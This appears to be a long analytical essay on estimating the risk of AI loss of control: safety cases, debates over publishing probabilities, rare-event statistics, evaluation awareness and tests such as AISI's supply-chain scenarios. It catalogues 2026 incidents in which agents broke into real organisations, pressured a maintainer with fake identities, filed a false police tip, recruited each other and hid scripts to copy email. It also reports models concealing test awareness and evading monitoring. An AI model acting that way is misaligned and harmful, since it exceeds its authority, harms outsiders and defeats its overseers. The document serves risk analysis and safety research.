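That conclusion holds only while a model plans in text that people can read. If models learn to plan without writing anything down, monitoring loses its best source of information. So Anthropic's claim 5, that safeguards would stop a model, depends partly on claim 1, that the model has no strong covert capabilities, and one development could undermine both.

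Gathering material to share with outsiders can also turn up incidents that a company missed. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records of its Claude models' work and found break-ins by the models at three companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material to share with METR then came across a set of records that the first search had missed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in those records, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

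These reviews are not a substitute for a regulator, because a company that dislikes its reviewer's findings can, for now, find another reviewer or do without one. Anthropic's policy promises only to work towards regular outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight of Anthropic, can request an external review of the Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not do so for the August edition.

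### Words that are hard to prove wrong

If a forecaster says 2% and the event happens, one can at least calculate how surprising it was. A rating of "low" does not allow even this. Unless a report attaches numbers to its words, readers will supply their own. Take claims 3 and 6, that undiscovered pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. Someone who reads these as 1% and 70% puts the chance that both the model and the safeguards fail at

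$$0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.3\%.$$

Someone who reads them as 10% and 55% gets 0.10 × 0.45, or 4.5%, which is 15 times as much. Britain's intelligence analysts avoid some of this ambiguity with a published scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, a range that would be alarming in a safety case.

A year without a catastrophe does not test the rating either, because that is the expected outcome whether the risk is 0.3% or 4.5%. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than model capabilities, so the true risk keeps rising until something happens, and that the lack of a disaster so far only slightly offsets this. The phrase "very low, but higher than before" fits his account, since it describes a risk that rises for months without leaving its category.

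A defender of safety cases can answer that the overall rating, "the risk is low", matters less than the claims supporting it, because people can test only those claims by experiment. For example, a tester can try to get past the monitoring, as METR's researcher did, and finding that a model keeps secrets well would count directly against claim 1. Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview also has a section on observations that could change its assessment. This is good practice, because a developer that names such observations in advance finds it harder to explain them away afterwards.

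The reply works less well for claims about undetected misalignment. Finding misalignment would refute claim 3, but failing to find any could mean that the claim is true or that the search was poor.

### The scenario that nobody listed

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on claim 7, because if the list of threats is missing something important, the verdict can be wrong even if all the other claims are true. In the spring of 2026, METR found such a gap in Anthropic's February report. The section on automated research treated the danger as coming from full automation, but METR objected that AI could substantially speed up research before that point, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. METR also doubted the report's survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

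STPA reduces the problem of incomplete hazard lists but does not solve it. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. Fault trees have the same weakness, but they can include an explicit number for unknown routes to loss of control. Verbal arguments tend to leave this allowance implicit in a claim such as "threat modelling is sufficient".

Some safeguards cover threats that nobody listed. An agent without access to the company's weights cannot steal them, whatever its motive or plan. A developer can therefore make its safety argument less dependent on its list of threats by limiting what a model can reach, instead of relying on monitors that look for particular kinds of misbehaviour. However, limiting access makes the agent less useful, and companies that want AI to do their research are giving their models more access.

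People who write safety cases may also stop looking for dangers too early, because their task is to show that something is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, and to give it the same access and as much time as the team arguing that it is safe.

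## Refusing to put a probability on it

Developers leave the total probability out of a safety case because the argument can work without one. Other people leave it out because they think nobody can produce a credible figure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of such figures. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, start from a similar lack of knowledge but conclude that developers should stop.

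### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these probabilities in public policy, not to researchers making forecasts or companies using them privately. They hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so if it acts on a probability, somebody has to explain where the number came from. They see three possible explanations: past cases, a theory, or a forecaster's judgement.

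Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare him with, but they can tolerate that. Extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record. Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions, for example, are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few to show a trend, and any rate would apply to current systems rather than the future ones people worry about. The lack of similar past cases is a weaker objection to estimating the risk of bounded loss of control, because some later steps in such a loss of control have human precedents.

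A theory can provide a probability when past cases are lacking. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from their sizes to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, the arrival date doesn't indicate whether people could control it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that chance has to guess it.

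That leaves forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

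A forecaster's record, which is what people usually use to decide whom to trust, shows little about how well that person judges very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, reliably showed who was better. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

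These figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score. The tournament had only 172, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in AI safety circles. The two set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Results published in 2025 showed that both groups in the tournament had underestimated AI's progress.

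### Policies that don't need an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the true risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. In a comment under their essay, a reader objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader adds that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. It is hard to see how the essay's own argument could answer this objection well.

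Another reader argues that AI forecasters lack a clear baseline like the one a climate scientist has when estimating the damage if nobody cuts emissions. Developers make AI controllable partly because customers won't buy a product that ignores them, so there is no clear case of AI development without safety work. It is therefore unclear what a forecaster should assume people will do about the danger.

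In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then resolved the question with more measurements. While the risk from AI remains unresolved, the essay recommends resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

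They also want governments to promote competition and open models, and admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments do this cautiously and be ready to change course, but they are still betting that their view of AI is right. Resilience would also do little against strict loss of control, because there may be nobody left to recover.

The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They now want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and are "cautiously optimistic" that methods of control can keep pace with more capable agents. They have not withdrawn their essay on probabilities,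 and *At a glance*, a guide to their work, still lists it as foundational.

### Mines that nobody can detect

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the case for stopping in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), which MIRI published in a series that represents the authors' own views. The paper reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025.

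Bridge engineers know roughly how bad a failure could be, and even the worst collapse won't kill a billion people, but developers of the most advanced AI don't know the limits of what could go wrong. Collman and colleagues compare these developers to people crossing a minefield, who need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they can't detect yet. The researchers found that most frameworks attempted the first task and some made progress on the second, but work on the third was largely absent.

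Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that no threat outside the company's evaluations posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because nobody understood that capability well enough. Collman and colleagues object that a danger isn't small just because it is poorly understood. Anthropic could have justified the omission with a claim that the risk from persuasion was below a stated percentage.

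Tests don't remove this uncertainty, because they show only the minimum a model can do. Researchers had already found that prompting models to reason step by step let them do things nobody thought they could. A capable system might also search for routes its developer had overlooked, so covering 99% of the possible routes could stop only 1% of the attempts. Developers have since rewritten several of these frameworks, and Anthropic now explicitly claims that its list of threats is sufficient, though it still doesn't give a probability that the claim is wrong.

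Collman and colleagues think that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. They want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, and they expect an honest estimate would show that the present approach fails this test. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they favor numerical estimates. They want developers to publish the total risk they expect, how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests will miss a danger and how much risk they would accept, even if some of these figures are guesses. But Collman and colleagues give no figure for the likelihood of an extinction-scale disaster, which they call "very high".

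An incomplete list shows that the risk may be higher than a developer believes, but not how much higher. To conclude that the risk is "very high", Collman and colleagues need a separate argument that people could not control a superintelligent system. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that argument. The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Collman and colleagues think that whoever creates the danger should have to justify it.

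The two sides still disagree, including about the incidents of summer 2026. On 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan described the incidents as primarily a security story, in which the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. Two days later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described them as autonomous swarms coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

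### Deciding without a probability

Decision theorists have long studied choices in which nobody knows the probabilities. One approach replaces the single figure with a range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains a version of this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your "belief" in rolling a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two measures your ignorance. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

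An expert can likewise divide her view of an AI catastrophe into evidence for it ($C$), evidence against it ($N$) and ignorance, which add up to one. Her single probability is then

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

A probability of 25% could mean 25% support for a catastrophe and 75% against, with no ignorance. It could also mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which makes the plausibility of a catastrophe 99.7%. Lohn shows that a sceptic who says 0.1% and a worried expert who says 25% could both put the evidence for a catastrophe at 0.05%, if the sceptic sees much more evidence against it than the expert does.

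The method can give very different answers depending on how experts treat their remaining uncertainty. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If both treat it as evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard formulas the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that such formulas can give strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging evidence than at judging probabilities. A range of 0.1% to 99.7% also doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

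A decision-maker needs a rule for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can let a company release an AI system now or make it wait until the safeguards improve. Releasing the system now gains the country $100 billion if it stays under control and loses the country $80 billion if control fails. Waiting gains and loses nothing. Experts put the chance of failure anywhere between 1% and 60%.

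| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the option with the least bad worst outcome | Release could lose $80 billion, waiting nothing | Wait |
| Release only if the expected result is good across the whole range | At 60%, 0.4 × $100 billion − 0.6 × $80 billion = −$8 billion | Wait |
| Treat both outcomes as equally likely | 0.5 × $100 billion − 0.5 × $80 billion = +$10 billion | Release |
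| Keep the largest possible regret small | Release could turn out $80 billion worse than waiting, and waiting $100 billion worse than release | Release |

All four rules have respectable defenders, and the government has the same information in each case.

It could also look for an option that does tolerably well whether or not control holds. Suppose a release to a few closely monitored customers would gain $60 billion if control holds and lose $10 billion if it fails. This is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is at most $40 billion worse than the best, a smaller maximum shortfall than either of the original options has. For the most dangerous systems, there may be no such compromise. Collman and colleagues point out that training can itself be catastrophically dangerous, in which case a careful release comes too late.

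If a failure would cost $1 trillion instead of $80 billion, all four rules favour waiting over a full release. This is the usual case for precaution, which puts avoiding a severe outcome first even when the evidence is incomplete. But the worst-case rule ignores likelihood, so it would forbid the release even if the chance of failure were one in a trillion. If a less careful company might build the system first and lose control of it, waiting could also end in a $1 trillion loss, and the rule would rank the two options equally. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which is about misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification than other policies because it restricts people before there is clear evidence that the harm will happen.

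### Whether to state the number anyway

People who favour estimates reply that nobody can avoid judging likelihood, because every decision to proceed or halt depends on it. In the $1 trillion version of the example, release has a positive expected result only if the chance of failure $p$ satisfies

$$100(1-p) - 1{,}000\,p > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%.$$

An official who weighs gains against losses and approves the release is acting as if the risk were below 9.1%, whether or not she says so. Saying so lets others challenge her. Collman and colleagues expect critics to call the developers' figures wrong, and see this as a large part of the reason to publish them. Similarly, reviewers could attack the error margins in the Reactor Safety Study only because the study had stated them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product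 manager at Metaculus, also defends the use of probabilities. According to a summary posted with it, probabilities make it possible to track who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can usefully forecast AI progress, but a good record there is weak evidence of skill at judging the risk of extinction.

The reply is sound up to a point, but a decision does not always reveal a probability. An official who follows the worst-case rule may wait even though she thinks failure very unlikely. The gains and losses are also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody even knows whether some restrictions would reduce the danger or increase it. Still, they cannot avoid judging likelihood entirely, because being "cautiously optimistic" about control is a judgement of likelihood, even without a number.

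Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to publishing a probability is that it gives the number undeserved authority. Experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk, but they prefer it to such estimates because it states the concern bluntly and doesn't use numbers to make it look precise.

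In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly anyone asked what the estimate was based on.

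Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, not to stop publishing. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing this and advise policymakers to ignore surveys that report only an average. Collman and colleagues also want every figure explained. A developer could meet both requests by publishing its range, its reasons and the probability at which it would change its decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object if a government restricted AI because of that estimate.

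## What tests and incidents show about likelihood

People who publish a probability of losing control of AI look at much the same evidence as those who refuse to give one. It comes from tests of AI models and from incidents, most of them in 2026, in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. A modeller can count both and would want to turn the counts into a rate.

### When a test finds nothing

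Suppose a developer runs an agent $n$ times and it never tries to evade its operators. If the true chance of an attempt is $p$ per run and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

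because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million if one of them goes wrong.

The rule gives an upper bound, and the true rate may be far below it. Laplace's rule, applied to the same record, gives an estimate of about a third of that bound.

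OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a test using 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to a coding agent. Astra redid the last turn of each task, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour for severity. No task received the top grade, 4, which was for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a company whose agents do a million such tasks a day would have about 55 of these events daily.

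This ceiling also assumes that the monitor catches every such event. If it catches only half, the ceiling doubles to about 1 in 9,000. OpenAI has checked the monitor's grade of 4 only on artificial examples, because every other grade of 4 so far has been a false alarm.

The more important assumption is that the tests resemble use. Even millions of tests don't show what happens under conditions they leave out. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra worked on only the last turn of each conversation, and another AI model made up most of its tools' output. The simulation would probably miss a plan that unfolded over several days. OpenAI also warns that its staff's coding tasks differ from what customers do with the model.

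Making the tests more realistic makes them slower and more expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168. Three million attempts at that price would cost about $500 million, and the developer might well replace the model before anyone analysed the results.

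In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed one way to learn about rare behaviour from smaller samples. It relies on the fact that some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a bad answer. They estimate the probability of a bad answer for each prompt in a sample, even when that probability is tiny, and then measure how the highest probability rises as the sample grows.

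As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in ten million tries, the worst of 1,000 once in a million, and the worst of 10,000 once in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of ten million prompts will produce it about once in 100 tries. A developer who tried each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that they could make useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

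The method is promising for short answers from a chatbot but harder to apply to an agent that works for days, because the chance of any one course of action among so many is hard to calculate. It also requires later prompts to come from the same mix as the sample, so it can't account for an opportunity that never arises in testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests resemble real use even less if the model can tell the two apart. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.

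In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. In Apollo Research's more artificial scenarios, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

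Low rates of misbehaviour are hard to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for its tests and Astra often recognised them.

A simple correction for awareness assumes that the recognised runs are otherwise like the rest. On that assumption, if Astra recognised half of the runs and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the rest would be about 0.34%, which is still low. But a model might recognise exactly the tests that offer a serious opportunity to do harm, and then no simple correction would work. AISI also raises the possibility that a sophisticated model would sabotage its developer only when confident of success. AISI's tests might never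 give the model that confidence.

The measurements are also minimums, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and could solve harder problems without writing any reasoning. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests that Astra may be deliberately leaving its awareness of tests out of its chain of thought. That is speculation, but nobody can rule it out by reading the chain of thought. Models can also learn a lot from the test environment itself. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it and who the human operator was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

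OpenAI has two replies to the worry that Astra did well because it knew it was being tested. First, it removed every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3, the grade for serious actions such as disabling monitoring. Second, it showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation, so Sol seems to have found the simulation fairly convincing.

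Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. A model may attack its targets more freely if it classifies them as imaginary, just as a pilot in a flight simulator may try something he would never do with passengers on board.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

That possibility complicates an alarming test result that AISI reported in September 2026. In a simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). A supply-chain attack compromises software in order to reach its users. All the targets were outside the scope of the task.

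AISI had designed the conditions to make such behaviour likely. Each model faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge, its earlier attempts had apparently failed, and somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports the rate over 90 scenarios. Most began with a summary of work the model had supposedly done already, so AISI could study the critical moment without running the long series of steps before it.

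This is a sensible way to study rare behaviour, but the result is a conditional probability. To get the rate in ordinary use, a modeller would need

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail}),$$

and AISI's test provides only the middle factor. Suppose safeguards always fail. If one task in 10,000 puts Astra in a situation like this, it would complete an attack in about 3 of every 100,000 tasks. If only one task in ten million does so, the figure is 3 in 100 million. The test was not meant to measure how common the situation is.

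The middle factor is not very stable either. OpenAI's system card gives an early result from the same work: Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. The rate fell thirtyfold, to 2 of 500 (0.4%), when the instructions excluded the internet more explicitly. Astra asked for permission in many runs, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automated.

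OpenAI had meanwhile run a similar test and found the opposite ranking. It gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra was better at staying within its authority, while AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tests presented different temptations. If they are, neither rate measures a general tendency that a modeller could use in a different kind of scenario.

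It is also unclear whether Astra believed its targets were real. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly noticed mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that its environment is simulated, the danger is lower than the 29.2% suggests. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they attacked real targets. Such mistakes can lead a model to do harm even if it is harmless whenever it judges its situation correctly.

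The hacking test that AISI reported in December measured how likely an attempted break-in is to succeed, not how likely a model is to attempt one, because AISI had told the models to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

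### The incidents of 2026

Simulations don't show whether a model would do the same to real people, but in 2026 several models did. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such case in unusual detail. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

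Other cases involved more agents or did more damage, but outsiders know less about them. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* cites an estimate by METR and Redwood Research that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Anthropic case, in which Claude models broke into three organisations after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a similar case involving Google's Gemini and a case in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health scheme.

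More cases have become public since the beginning of October. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) covers an incident that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes, in Russian, an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs, whose agents tried to get confidential information from the research group Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a near miss that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November.

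| Date | Setting | AI systems involved | Known denominator | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–July | Outside contractor's security test, connected to the internet by mistake | Several Claude models | About 141,000 records in Anthropic's first search | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic found them later in its records |
| May | Misconfigured test environment | A Gemini model | Unknown | Break-ins at three companies | Unknown |
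| June | OpenAI research agent and the Medicare statistics portal | One agent | Unknown | Access to public and non-public files | Australia's prime minister confirmed the case in September |
| July | Agents using public websites | Anthropic agents | Unknown | A false murder tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI security test that should have been isolated | About 700 agents | 1,206 agents in this test | Break-in to parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI noticed on 19 July |
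| 25–28 July | AISI security test with deliberate internet access | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 122 runs, 10 with unauthorised actions | None that AISI could find | AISI stopped everything within about an hour of discovery |
| 20 October | Trajectory Labs experiment with an impossible task | About 40 agents | One experiment | Attempts to reach Epoch AI's confidential records | Some agents found the live site again after researchers moved them to a copy |
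| Disclosed 18 November | OpenAI agent whose context had been reset | One agent | Unknown | None: it wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them | None needed |

Anthropic also disclosed in October that an agent had submitted a federal form against instructions and that an agent had taken data from a state website without paying for it.

Most of these cases are deviations under Apollo's three bands, because people stopped the agents once they noticed them. But Stuart Russell calls such events "significant loss of control", and says that OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure. Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as loss of control depends partly on whether people who don't know they need to stop a system count as unable to stop it.

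### What the incident rate measures

AISI's 10 runs out of 122 give a rate of 8.2%, the only rate in the table with a clear denominator. That figure averages very different models. Nine of the 10 came from the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and one came from the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of 3%. The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%.

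The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the unauthorised actions came from a single sustained effort. An analyst might therefore count these as ten events, or as one event and its consequences.

The same choice makes the Hugging Face figures almost meaningless as a rate. If each agent counts separately, about 58% of the 1,206 took part. But the agents were exchanging messages and recruiting one another, so it may be better to count this as one event in an unknown number of OpenAI tests. For Anthropic, three cases in the first 141,000 records is about 1 in 47,000. Adding the fourth case and using the 481 million records that Anthropic searched afterwards gives about 1 in 120 million. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the two searches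 presumably covered different mixes of work.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had turned off the filters and allowed internet access, and it says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. OpenAI points out that AISI did not tell the agents in its instructions what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to the agent to solve as intended. The software developer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents in this position attacked real targets.

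The incidents still deserve some weight, because some of AISI's agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Misconfiguration is also part of the risk. Anthropic, Google and AISI all had trouble with it within a few months, and a company that uses thousands of agents will presumably make similar mistakes outside its tests. An estimate of the real rate therefore needs to include how often people make such mistakes.

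The known incidents also leave out those that nobody has found or disclosed. AISI noticed its own case three days after it began, because of unusual network traffic. OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found a January break-in only in August. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The count for 2026 will therefore probably keep rising after the year ends.

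Developers also choose, within the law, what to publish. A company that searches its records thoroughly and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. By contrast, a survey by the security company Salt Security found that nearly half of the professionals who responded had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. That figure includes suspicions and probably many trivial cases, so it isn't a better base rate than the handful of famous incidents.

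The record is more useful for estimating single steps of a scenario. Before 2026, a modeller had to guess how long an agent might act against outsiders before its operators noticed. There are now several observed delays, from three days to about seven months. Most of these agents weren't trying to stay hidden from their operators for long, so a more careful agent might take longer to find.

### From near misses to severe accidents

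Engineers in other fields have learned a great deal from near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to turn off the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the fault after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island with the reactor near full power.

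Aviation has a similar pair of cases. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that was the opposite of the one from their onboard collision-avoidance system. The same kind of conflict contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people.

Since 1979, partly on the advice of Lewis and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has turned near misses into estimates. For each one, its analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In a simple version, the estimated rate of severe accidents is

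$$\lambda = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_k}{T},$$

where each $c$ is the chance that a near miss would have become a severe accident, and $T$ is the total operating time. Suppose there are ten near misses in 1,000 reactor-years. Eight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a core melt and two had a 1 in 100 chance. The estimate is 0.0208/1,000, or about one core melt in 48,000 reactor-years. The two serious cases contribute 96% of it, so a plain count of near misses would be misleading.

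The method requires operators to report near misses consistently and a known amount of operating time. Both are missing for AI, but better record-keeping could provide them. The values of $c$ are much harder to supply. A nuclear analyst knows which pumps were still working and how often such pumps fail. In AISI's worst case, the remaining safeguard was one person's suspicion. Researchers could measure how often people in his position approve malicious code, but they would then have to estimate how likely the agent was to go on to a position where nobody could stop it, and there is no record of any agent doing that.

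Suppose two modellers both accept the eight entries in the table as a year's near misses. One thinks each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in strict loss of control, and the other thinks one in a hundred. Their estimates for the year are 0.0008% and 8%. The incidents don't help decide between them, because they disagree only about $c$.

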